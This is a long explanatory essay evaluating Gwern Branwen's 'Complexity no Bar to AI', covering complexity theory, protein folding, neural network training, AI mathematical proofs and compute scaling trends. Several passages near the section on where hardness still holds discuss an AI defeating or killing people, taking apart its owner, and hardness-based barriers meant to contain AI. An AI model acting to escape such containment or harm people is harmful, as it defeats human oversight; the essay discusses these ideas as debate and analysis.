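# Gwern's "Complexity no Bar to AI" and how it held up

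## The argument from complexity theory and the essay that answered it

*Complexity no Bar to AI* is an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on statistics, psychology and machine learning who publishes on a personal website. It responds to an argument against the idea that artificial intelligence could greatly change the world. The argument relies on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve different kinds of problems. It holds that many of the problems an intelligent agent has to solve get steeply harder as they grow, so a machine smarter than people would soon reach the same limits as people and do only slightly better. Branwen accepts the mathematics but denies that it puts any useful limit on AI.

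### What complexity theory measures

Complexity theorists usually measure how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, n, rather than how many seconds it takes. They describe this growth in O-notation. A running time is O(n²) if there is some constant c such that, for all large enough n, the algorithm takes at most c·n² steps. O-notation omits the constant, which could be 2 or 2 billion, and the speed of the computer.

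For example, sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about half a trillion comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way and then merges them. This takes O(n log n) steps, or about 20 million for a million names, which is fast enough to sort almost any list that fits in a computer.

The travelling salesman problem is harder. A salesman has to visit n cities once each and return home by the shortest route. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 60 quadrillion. Some methods are faster than trying every route, but the best proven upper limit on the number of steps needed for an exact answer still roughly doubles with each added city.

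P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps (such as n² or n³). NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution, however long it takes to find one. "Is there a round trip shorter than 5,000 km?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a trip can add up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the rest. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. The examples that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives in *P vs. NP for Dummies* are scheduling flights, packing boxes, optimally folding proteins and finding short proofs of theorems, which are all the same problem in different encodings. Aaronson (2005) suggested that physicists might treat this intractability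 as a constraint on new theories, something like the second law of thermodynamics.

Branwen uses these terms a bit loosely. The essay uses "NP" to mean difficult problems, but the correct term is "NP-hard". NP also contains every easy problem in P, since anyone who can solve a problem quickly can also check a solution quickly. Branwen also writes of problems becoming NP-hard as the data increases, but NP-hardness is a property of the problem as a whole, not of its large instances. Neither slip affects the essay's replies much.

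An algorithm can be much slower in its worst case than on average. Quicksort, another sorting method, picks one item, puts the smaller items on one side of it and the larger ones on the other, and repeats this on each side. In the worst case, such as when every pick is the smallest item left, it takes O(n²) steps. On lists in random order it averages O(n log n), and in practice it is usually faster than merge sort. However, an attacker who can choose the input can force the worst case and tie up a server.

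"Random order" matters there because an average has to be taken over something. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Complexity No Bar to AI* was wary of people who call an NP-hard problem easy "in the average case" without naming a distribution of inputs. The same objection applies to Branwen, who writes about the average case of the travelling salesman problem but seems to mean the routes that logistics companies actually plan. That meaning is reasonable, but it makes his claim an observation about practice rather than a theorem.

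### Naam and Myhrvold

Ramez Naam, who wrote the science fiction novels *Nexus* and *Crux*, also taught at Singularity University. In February 2014 he wrote two guest posts for the blog of the novelist Charlie Stross. SelfAwarePatterns' *Hertling says singularity closer than appears, and a brief comment* (2014), a blog notice from 15 February, mentions both. Naam argued against the "hard takeoff" he found in a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, in which the first machine smarter than people builds a smarter one in less time than it took to build the first, and so on until each round takes less than a second.

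Naam objected that most real-world problems don't scale linearly. His main example was chemistry, which he kept in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an update of the first post for his own site. Computational chemists started work in the 1950s and now get trillions of times more computing power per dollar, but their problems are still hard. Modeling molecules exactly would require solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible beyond a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, scale as n². Naam also lists protein folding as a hard problem (Branwen's essay now points to AlphaFold 2 at that spot).

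The second post, "Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye", applied the point to minds. Naam wrote that making a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard as making one of intelligence 1, and that the difficulty might grow with the square or cube of intelligence, or even exponentially. He concluded from a reader's spreadsheet that almost any such growth in difficulty rules out a runaway increase in intelligence.

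Naam also made arguments that did not depend on complexity. He pointed out that Intel has tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores designing better processors, and that this loop produced steady doublings and no explosion. He also thought that companies had little reason to build a sentient machine. Although he denied that AI would take off quickly, in the updated post he calls the arrival of human-level digital minds "a pretty tremendous thing", with or without a takeoff.

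Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, was answering yet another worry. The passage Branwen quotes comes from *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future of AI*, an article for Scientific American's blog network. Myhrvold mentions the South by Southwest festival as "last month" and a Gallup survey from March, so the article is almost certainly from April 2018. It fits with *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, a lecture from that February in which Myhrvold (2018) told a British audience that new technology had never been the main cause of mass unemployment.

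In the article he asks why computers did not make mathematicians obsolete. NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it had human "computers" in the 1960s. Part of his explanation is that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He concludes that people who push at that boundary need not worry about losing their jobs, "at least for now". He adds that intelligence is likewise a huge collection of tasks of differing complexity, and that the best AI had done so far was play games like chess and Go.

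Branwen replies that chess and Go are hard in the sense Myhrvold's argument needs. Deciding who wins from a given Go position, on a board of any size, is at least as hard as every problem in NP, yet machines beat the best human players without playing perfectly. This seems decisive against any inference from "hard for computers" to "safe for humans", because whatever makes the problem hard for computers makes it hard for humans too. The reply is weaker against Myhrvold's economic claim that better computers create more demand for people to work with them. By March 2025, GeekWire reported, Myhrvold thought AI still lacked the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it, but that machines would gain that ability.

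### The eight steps

So Branwen had one writer who doubted a fast takeoff and, later, another who doubted mass unemployment. The essay combines them into a single argument with a stronger conclusion than either of them drew, and Branwen says openly that this meant filling in gaps. Reworded, and with the replies alongside, it looks like this:

| Step | Claim | Branwen's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult complexity classes: planning routes, proving theorems, playing Go, training neural networks | The hardness results are about exact, general, worst-case solutions. An agent can approximate, specialise, use randomness or change the problem |
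| 2 | Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes | No separate reply. An example given under step 1 counts against it: exact travelling salesman solutions for up to 85,900 cities |
| 3 | The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than the others | Better code and hardware change the constant factor, and an agent can get hold of more computers |
| 4 | Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward | In a competition a small edge can win everything |
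| 5 | Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences | Small advantages compound |
| 6 | An AI that becomes the best agent therefore has only small long-term consequences | None needed; it is drawn from steps 1–5 |
| 7 | If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together do too | One can copy software onto as much hardware as there is, so there may be billions of AIs |
| 8 | AI will therefore have only small consequences in total | None needed; it is drawn from steps 6 and 7 |

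Branwen calls this argument valid, meaning that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but says that each of premises 1 to 5 is questionable or false. The argument is not strictly valid, because step 1 is about *most* tasks and step 6 is about everything an AI does. If one task in twenty scaled easily and was worth a fortune, every premise could be true and the conclusion false.

Branwen claims in the essay's summary that any one of the objections "destroys the argument" if it is true. That is correct, because the argument needs every step to hold, but its conclusion could still be true even if a step fails. Suppose approximate methods already bring a delivery company within 1% of the shortest possible routes. Step 1 then fails for route planning, but even a perfect AI could save that company only the last 1%, so the consequences might be small for a reason that isn't in the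 eight steps. Branwen would answer that shippers have thin profit margins and that the last 1% or so is a major advantage. That may well be right, but it is the reply to step 4. One reply is enough to defeat the argument, while a case that AI will have *large* consequences needs several of them to hold together, and to hold for tasks that matter.

Six of the premises (1 to 5, and 7) don't follow from others. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. That is roughly the minimum probability of the conclusion on those numbers. The conclusion could be more probable, because AI might turn out to matter little for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as slow physical experiments. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a reply to Naam that Branwen links to, compared the whole question to Drake's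 equation for the number of alien civilisations, because both involve a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Branwen comes closest to attacking the conclusion itself in a parable. Two nematodes, with 302 neurons each, debate whether there could be a far more intelligent "transworm". The sceptic says that navigating mazes is exponentially difficult, so even a worm with many more neurons would do only slightly better. A week later a developer flattens their compost heap to build townhouses. The sceptic's argument follows the same eight steps, with worms in place of humans, and its conclusion is false because humans exist. Reasoning of this form can therefore go badly wrong, but it may not when applied to humans and AI, since the gap between them could be smaller than the gap between worms and humans.

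### How old the essay is

The essay can't safely be scored as a forecast from 2014, because its earliest dated traces are from the summer of 2016. Branwen may well have started it in 2014, when Naam's posts and Hertling's reply were new, and quotes the first post in its original wording, before Naam changed the arithmetic. But the essay first appears in *Bibliography (96)*, the list of links in Branwen's July 2016 newsletter, where new writings go, and again in *Bibliography (236)*, the list for the summary of that year. In August, the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, included it as a news item and summarized it as an argument that complexity theory gives little reason to doubt that AI can surpass human intelligence (MIRI, 2016). There could still be an older draft, since Branwen's newsletter covers major changes as well as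 new pieces, and *Changelog* describes the writing on the site as "often so incremental".

Some passages carry their own earliest dates. A digression on how spies get around encryption mentions Heartbleed, a software flaw that became public in April 2014. The remarks on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can't be older than January 2016, when DeepMind announced it, and a comparison of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen with the program Komodo is explicitly "as of 2016". The Myhrvold quotation and the retort to it must date from April 2018 or later, and a footnote to that retort describes the state of Go as of 2018. The pointer to AlphaFold 2 can't predate that system's debut in late 2020, and another footnote cites a 2021 paper on the mistakes of professional Go players. Branwen's site also labels years with how long ago they were, and the labels in this text count from 2024. (One of them is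 attached to the number 1000 in the worm parable, where it means neurons.)

The most important passages have no such marks. The list of eight steps, the core of the replies to steps 1, 3 and 5, and the conclusion could date from 2014 or 2016. MIRI's one-sentence summary shows that the main thesis was in place by August 2016, which is the safest date to give it. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that March. Branwen's discussion of Go therefore explains something that had already happened, and the same is true of his discussion of protein folding.

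### What Branwen concludes

The essay's conclusion is more modest than its opening summary. It holds that complexity classes are too general to reveal much about what humans, AIs or any other agents can do, and show at most that none of them is omnipotent. Deriving a limit on AI from computing resources would require a much more detailed analysis, starting from how efficiently an AI uses data and how good its algorithms are. The analysis would have to establish how much improving these would increase the AI's capabilities, how that would affect its performance across a range of tasks and its ability to get more resources, and what economic, military or social effects would follow. Branwen doesn't attempt this analysis for the opposite view either, and doesn't estimate how capable AI will become or when.

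## Problems that are hard in theory and solved in practice

According to steps 1 and 2 of the complexity argument, most of an agent's tasks are NP-hard or worse, so agents can solve them only at small sizes. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of an NP-hard problem, but people have solved large instances of it. Branwen cites an exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities across the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

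A solver improves a tour by swapping pieces of it, without checking every route, and separately computes a lower limit on the length of any tour. If the tour's length equals that limit, the tour is the best possible. Otherwise, the gap between them is the most by which the tour could be too long. The world tour is about 7.5 million km long, and a perfect one would be at most about 3,600 km shorter. The problem's hardness still matters because closing the last bit of the gap takes a lot of computation. The 85,900-city solution took over a century of processor time, spread across many machines.

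### Seven ways round a hardness result

Branwen lists seven ways round the hardness proofs behind step 1, roughly from the least to the most useful in practice:

1. The theory may change. A hardness proof could contain a mistake, could fail to cover quantum computers, or could rest on a conjecture that turns out to be false.
2. An algorithm can use randomness and accept a small chance of error. After a few repeat runs, a hardware glitch from a cosmic ray is the likelier cause of a wrong answer.
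3. Typical inputs may be much easier than the worst ones.
4. An algorithm can specialise. Sorting by comparison takes O(n log n) steps, but sorting whole numbers from a limited range takes only O(n).
5. An approximate answer may be good enough.
6. One can change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow white lines on the floor.
7. An AI can take on problems that humans never attempt, such as guessing where on Earth someone took a photograph from its pixels alone.

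Changing the theory has helped least. P versus NP is still open, and claims to have settled it tend to be dismissed. A Springer journal published one in 2025, "SAT requires exhaustive search", which Aaronson called a "nonsense paper". Quantum computers should speed up the simulation of molecules, but nobody knows a quantum algorithm that solves NP-hard problems quickly. Randomness often makes programs faster and simpler. However, as a reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out, it probably doesn't let programs solve any more problems in polynomial time, because most theorists expect that algorithms without randomness can solve the same ones.

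Typical inputs matter much more. SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true, is NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP). Branwen quotes Jussi Rintanen's *Planning as Satisfiability* (2012), in which a program solved a planning problem about satellites by turning it into a formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The search took 14.5 seconds. A random formula with only several hundred variables can take far longer if it has about 4.3 three-variable clauses per variable. The satellite formula is much larger, but it has a lot of structure that a solver can use. The assumption in step 2 that size is what makes a problem hard is therefore wrong.

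Approximation also depends on structure. In the traveling salesman problem, if the distances between cities can be any numbers, even guaranteeing a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest is NP-hard. Good guarantees exist for cities on a map, where a detour is never shorter than the direct road. So an agent can't always get around NP-hardness by approximating, and how often it can depends on how often real-world inputs have helpful structure.

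### Protein folding

Naam listed protein folding among the hard problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Ngo and Marks (1991) treated this as a search for the lowest-energy shape and proved that the search is NP-hard in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*.

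Their proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They represented each number as a straight stretch of chain of matching length, which could point in one of two directions, and fixed both ends of the chain in space. The chain can connect those two points only if the stretches pointing each way have the same total length. A fast method for finding the lowest-energy shape would therefore also solve the number problem. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998) proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* that folding is NP-complete even in a toy model with two kinds of amino acid on a flat grid.

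Cells don't make the chains used in these proofs. Ngo and Marks noted that a fast method would have to exploit properties of real proteins that rule such chains out, which is roughly what happened. *Starting at Go*, a history of the field, reports that by about 2010 researchers were giving up on physics alone and turning to evolutionary evidence. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as a species evolves, so comparing related sequences shows which parts of the chain are close to each other. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, takes a sequence and its relatives and outputs the folded protein's coordinates. It learned to do this from structures laboratories had already worked out.

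CASP14, held in 2020, was a blind test on proteins whose structures had not yet been published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

AlphaFold 2 specialises, approximates and changes the problem from minimising energy to recognising patterns. It comes with no guarantee. Hart's *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* gives a fast algorithm for a toy model of folding that always gets at least three-eighths of the best possible score, but AlphaFold is more useful to biologists.

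*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a LessWrong post, objects that nobody has solved the general folding problem. Evolution kept only sequences that fold reliably, and these belong to a few thousand families of shapes, so AlphaFold works on "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". The post is right that the general problem is unsolved, but it goes too far in adding that such a solver is guaranteed to fail outside the island. NP-hardness implies only that any fast method fails on some inputs, and protein designers routinely use AlphaFold to check sequences that evolution never produced. The objection hardly matters for step 1, because medicine and biology mostly need structures for proteins that evolution did produce.

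The more serious limit is the time it takes to collect the data. AlphaFold's training relied on decades of laboratory work, in which determining a single structure could take months or years. A Hacker News commenter argued more generally that an efficient shortcut may need data from physical experiments, which a faster computer doesn't speed up.

Computational chemistry, Naam's main example, is less settled. The computing time for the usual approximate method grows roughly as the cube of the system's size, and for a more accurate standard method as the seventh power. Naam's scaling figures were fine, but they don't determine what chemists can do, because chemists now also train neural networks on the results of such calculations. The networks estimate the energies of new molecules thousands of times faster, though less reliably for molecules unlike those in the training data.

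### Training neural networks

Step 1 also lists training neural networks, which Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved hard in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988). They considered a network with n inputs and three units, each of which outputs yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of training examples exactly.

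Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights using gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't contradict Blum and Rivest's result, because engineers don't need a perfect fit, they use smooth units instead of thresholds, and they can make the network much bigger than the task requires, which makes a good fit easier to find. They also train on real-world pictures and text, not on examples that encode a hard puzzle. Researchers only partly understand why this works so well, so the reply to step 1 rests on experience here rather than on a competing theorem.

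Gradient descent fails on some simple problems. *The subset parity learning problem* describes one in which someone secretly picks a subset of n bit positions and labels each n-bit string by whether it has an odd number of 1s in those positions. For large n, gradient-based training of any reasonable size almost certainly won't learn the rule. Yet eliminating variables, as in high-school algebra, finds the subset quickly from not many more than n examples. Gradient descent thus handles the useful cases of an NP-complete problem but fails on an easy one, so a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to what gradient descent will learn. Predicting that requires knowing something about the data.

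### Mathematics

Myhrvold reassured mathematicians by pointing to problems that computers will never be able to solve. It is still true that no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, and that even finding a proof of limited length is NP-hard in general. But mathematicians choose to work on particular statements that seem interesting and perhaps provable.

On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. It implies, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Humans had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. A version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, followed a day later. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

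A month later, AI solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which means finding the best value of something like profit under constraints such as limited materials. Branwen uses linear programming as an example of a problem that is intimidating in theory and manageable in practice. Hacker News readers correctly objected that it isn't NP-hard. Fast algorithms for it have existed for decades, but the number of steps they took depended on how many digits the input numbers had. The new algorithm removes that dependence. This is a rare success for the first way on Branwen's list, in which an open question resolves in the helpful direction.

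The other result went the opposite way, disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The constraints of a linear program form a many-dimensional shape, and the popular simplex method walks along its edges from corner to corner. The conjecture held that a fairly short walk always exists between any two corners. Since it is false, on some shapes the simplex method must take a very long walk from some corners, however cleverly it chooses its steps. Companies that use the simplex method will not notice any difference.

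These results show that Myhrvold's reason for reassurance was a bad one, though they don't settle P versus NP or show that AI can prove any theorem. Younger mathematicians seem to agree. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, and about 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, and so before the proofs described here. The survey measured expectations rather than job losses, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Myhrvold had also qualified his claim with "at least for now", and eight years is a reasonable reading of that phrase.

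### Where hardness still holds

In 2016 a complexity theorist debated the essay with Branwen on Reddit. The theorist agreed that complexity wouldn't stop an AI from beating people, or even killing them, but thought some tasks would be impossible for any AI. One was working out who wins from a random Go position under perfect play, which might be too hard even for a galaxy-sized quantum computer. The theorist added that humans can't do such tasks either. Branwen called that a "cute reversal" but didn't accept it as an answer to Naam, because AIs and humans could still be stuck at the same level.

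Chaotic systems, in which small errors grow so fast that long forecasts fail, are more of a problem for Branwen. The theorist suggested that the world's reaction to an AI's political manoeuvres might be chaotic. Branwen answered with a line attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. This works for a flight computer, which keeps an unstable jet level without forecasting every gust. It doesn't help an agent that can't intervene, or one whose interventions set off reactions that are just as hard to predict.

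The theorist's best example was cryptography. If two devices can only edit and encrypt text, and a wire connects them, an AI that wants to read the messages has to break the encryption or get at one of the devices. Branwen replied, correctly, that spies usually do get at the devices, but as the theorist said, defenders then know what to guard. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from a venture capital firm, turns this into a proposal to surround AI with barriers based on hard problems, which stay hard however clever the attacker is. *10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), a LessWrong post on Branwen's side, grants that even a superintelligence may never break some ciphers, but doubts that this would protect anyone from an AI that could take apart the computer and its owner.

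Secure encryption also needs more than P ≠ NP. It needs problems that are hard on average but easy for anyone with the secret key. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima call it a long-standing open question whether average-case hardness in NP would yield even one-way functions, the easy-to-compute, hard-to-reverse functions that most cryptography requires. The barriers are probably sound, but they rest on stronger assumptions than the one Pebblebed emphasises.

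A different objection came up on LessWrong, where one reader had recommended Branwen's essay with the comment that a problem's complexity class is approximately zero evidence about whether an AI can solve it. Another replied that it is decent evidence, because if you hear that sorting takes O(n log n) steps, you should expect it to be easy, and if you hear that no fast classical method is known for simulating quantum mechanics, you should expect that to be hard. The first reader then withdrew the strong claim. That seems right, since a hardness proof is a good reason to doubt that a straightforward exact method will work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone will find a useful substitute.

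### Proofs that human-like AI is intractable

Since 2024, several researchers have applied complexity theory to AI itself instead of to the tasks it faces. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer who can draw perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. The engineer has to find a program, within a size limit, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance, and only has to succeed with a small probability. They prove that this task is intractable.

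The proof relies on a problem already known to be hard. You are given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Your task is to find out which is true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, you could run it on these strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program scored noticeably above chance, you would know that a perfect one exists. Since this problem is NP-hard, no such method exists unless fast randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that get human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations. In 2026, Van Rooij and Guest published a further critique, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which Radboud University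 publicised.

Most of Branwen's seven ways don't get around this theorem. Approximation doesn't help because the target is already barely above chance, and randomness doesn't help because the engineer is already allowed to fail most of the time. Specialising does work. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the strings in the borrowed problem can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, whereas human behaviour follows particular patterns. A method might therefore learn from people and fail on the strings. The theorem only rules out a method that learns from every such source of data, which is much more than an AI company needs. Guerzhoy adds that if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, the same proof would show that image recognition is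 intractable. Neural networks have recognised those images well since 2012.

This kind of overreach is easy in learning theory. The standard definition of learning, as Hirahara and Nanashima note in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, requires success on all functions in a class and all distributions of examples. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it contains the hard patterns. One could argue that it does, because people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy answers that people do this with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the intermediate steps are in the data. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. Language models predict human text far better than chance at every length people have tried, though van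 Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns situations that grow without limit. And an AI could prove theorems or run a company without being much like a person.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a narrower argument about language models. A model that reads N tokens (words or pieces of words) performs about N²·d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A small Llama model performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, whether the question is easy or hard. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve some problems only if they have more time. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task that needs more steps than the model performs, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate", and that a second model can't reliably check the answer.

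The core of this argument is correct for an answer produced in a single pass, but several of the examples don't fit it. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which is 2n² numbers, so the square of its length, N², is at least 4n⁴. That gives the model more than enough steps, though it may not have learned to use them. Another example is counting the strings of length k that can be formed from a set of tokens. Sikka and Sikka treat this as being as hard as listing them all, but the count can be calculated directly, as 2ᵏ for two tokens.

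Their travelling salesman example assumes that the checker may not use bounds, heuristics or approximations. Under that rule, checking that a 20-city tour is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. But people used bounds to verify the 85,900-city tour, and a textbook method solves 20 cities exactly in a few hundred million steps.

The bigger gap is that a model can keep writing, and each new token brings another round of computation, so a model that reasons at length before answering performs many more steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each round has the same limited complexity and the token budget is too small for many tasks. The same is true of a processor, which performs simple operations one after another and eventually runs out of time. A model can also write a program and run it, which is Branwen's sixth way, and Sikka and Sikka accept that combined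 systems can do more than a single model. Their theorem is a reason not to trust a quick answer to a long calculation, but it doesn't limit what an agent with tools can do beyond the limits that apply to all computers.

Related proofs show that any language model must give false answers on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but argues that, with good enough training data, the probability of meeting such an input can be made very small. Like Branwen's average-case argument, this depends on which inputs occur in practice.

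In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence and the environments it copes with are complex systems whose behaviour no obtainable model can capture. This argument doesn't rely on complexity classes, and most of Branwen's list doesn't address it, although people also manage in these environments without an exact model. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss rising benchmark scores partly because test answers leak into training data. That is a fair complaint about many benchmarks, but it can't explain the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, because there was no existing answer to leak.

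## More computing power, and whether the essay foresaw scaling

Suppose an agent's tasks are hard and none of Branwen's seven ways around them helps. According to step 3 of the complexity argument, the best agent then solves only slightly larger problems than the others. Branwen answers that the best agent may have much faster machines and code, or many more machines.

### Faster machines and more machines

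Two agents can face the same asymptotic scaling but run at very different speeds because their constant factors differ. Branwen writes that careful code and specialised chips can gain "multiple orders of magnitude", enough to make the largest feasible input several times bigger. The constant factor can even outweigh the asymptotic scaling. The computer scientist Donald Knuth tested four algorithms for connecting a set of points using links with the smallest total weight. The sophisticated algorithm he expected to win ran two to three times slower than an old, simple one.

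How much a speed-up helps depends on the problem. If the number of steps grows as n², a machine that is a million times faster can handle an input 1,000 times larger. If it grows as n³, the input can be 100 times larger. But if the steps double with each added city, as in the best proven limit for the exact travelling salesman problem, the faster machine can handle only about 20 more cities. So step 3 is correct for problems that really do take exponential time, and Branwen's "several times" holds only for problems whose steps grow more slowly. For the exponential ones, he has to rely on his reply to step 1.

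The other reply is that a powerful agent can get more computers. Naam's second post worked out how much intelligence a fixed amount of computing produces at each level, and Branwen objects that nothing keeps the amount fixed. He thinks that increases of "thousands or millions of times" can overcome the steep computing requirements. Naam had acknowledged that his graphs left out new hardware arriving over time, though that was a lot to leave out. However, a million computers help at most as much as one computer a million times faster, so they don't get an agent much further on exponential problems either.

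### How much computing power the labs added

Training compute has grown by about as much as Branwen said. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates how many operations were used to train each of hundreds of notable models. The first row below is the largest training run it lists for 2014.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of the 2014 run |
|---|---|---|---|
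| SNM-skip (language) | December 2014 | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go) | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 6 |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| GPT-4 (language and images) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70,000 |
| Grok 4 (language and images) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 million |

Some of these estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes them, gives 90% ranges from a factor of 3 either way for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative cases. But even if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 were 31 times too high, the increase since 2014 would still be more than 50,000-fold.

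Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, or about 10,000 times in all. Most of that growth came from higher spending. Training costs rose 3.5 times a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, and those two rates multiply to about 5. Six years of better chips at that rate would have given only an 11-fold increase. So higher spending, Branwen's second reply, contributed far more to the growth than better chips, the hardware half of his first. These figures leave out gains from better software because they count operations and not what the operations achieve.

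Branwen was mostly thinking of an AI that acquires resources through its own intelligence. Instead, people bought the computers for it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A weaker version of Branwen's mechanism is at work, since useful models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute.

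This growth probably can't go on at the same rate for long. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while that of the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5, so those runs use a growing share of the supply. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the scaling since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier training runs to reach that length around 2027. Annual capital spending on AI is also approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI concludes that once the top labs hold much of the world's compute, they could keep up their pace only if the whole industry added compute faster, which would require dramatic economic changes.

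### What the extra computing power bought

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how surprised it is, on average, by the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of model size, of data and of training compute, with some of these trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For training compute, C, the exponent is about −0.05:

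loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

To halve the loss, you have to multiply C by a factor k for which k^(−0.05) = 1/2. That gives k = 2²⁰, or about a million. On this formula, the whole increase from the largest run of 2014 to Grok 4 would buy a little more than one halving. (The comparison is hypothetical, because the 2014 models had a different design.)

This formula has loss falling towards zero, which can't be right, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor:

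loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a model's loss as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain for an ideal model. Only the last two terms can shrink. Fitting the formula to more than 400 models gave an α of about 0.34 and a β of about 0.28. Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D. With the best split between N and D, both shrinking terms fall in proportion to C to the power −αβ/(α+β), or about −0.15. Halving the part of the loss above E therefore takes roughly 90 times the compute, and halving it twice takes about 8,000 times.

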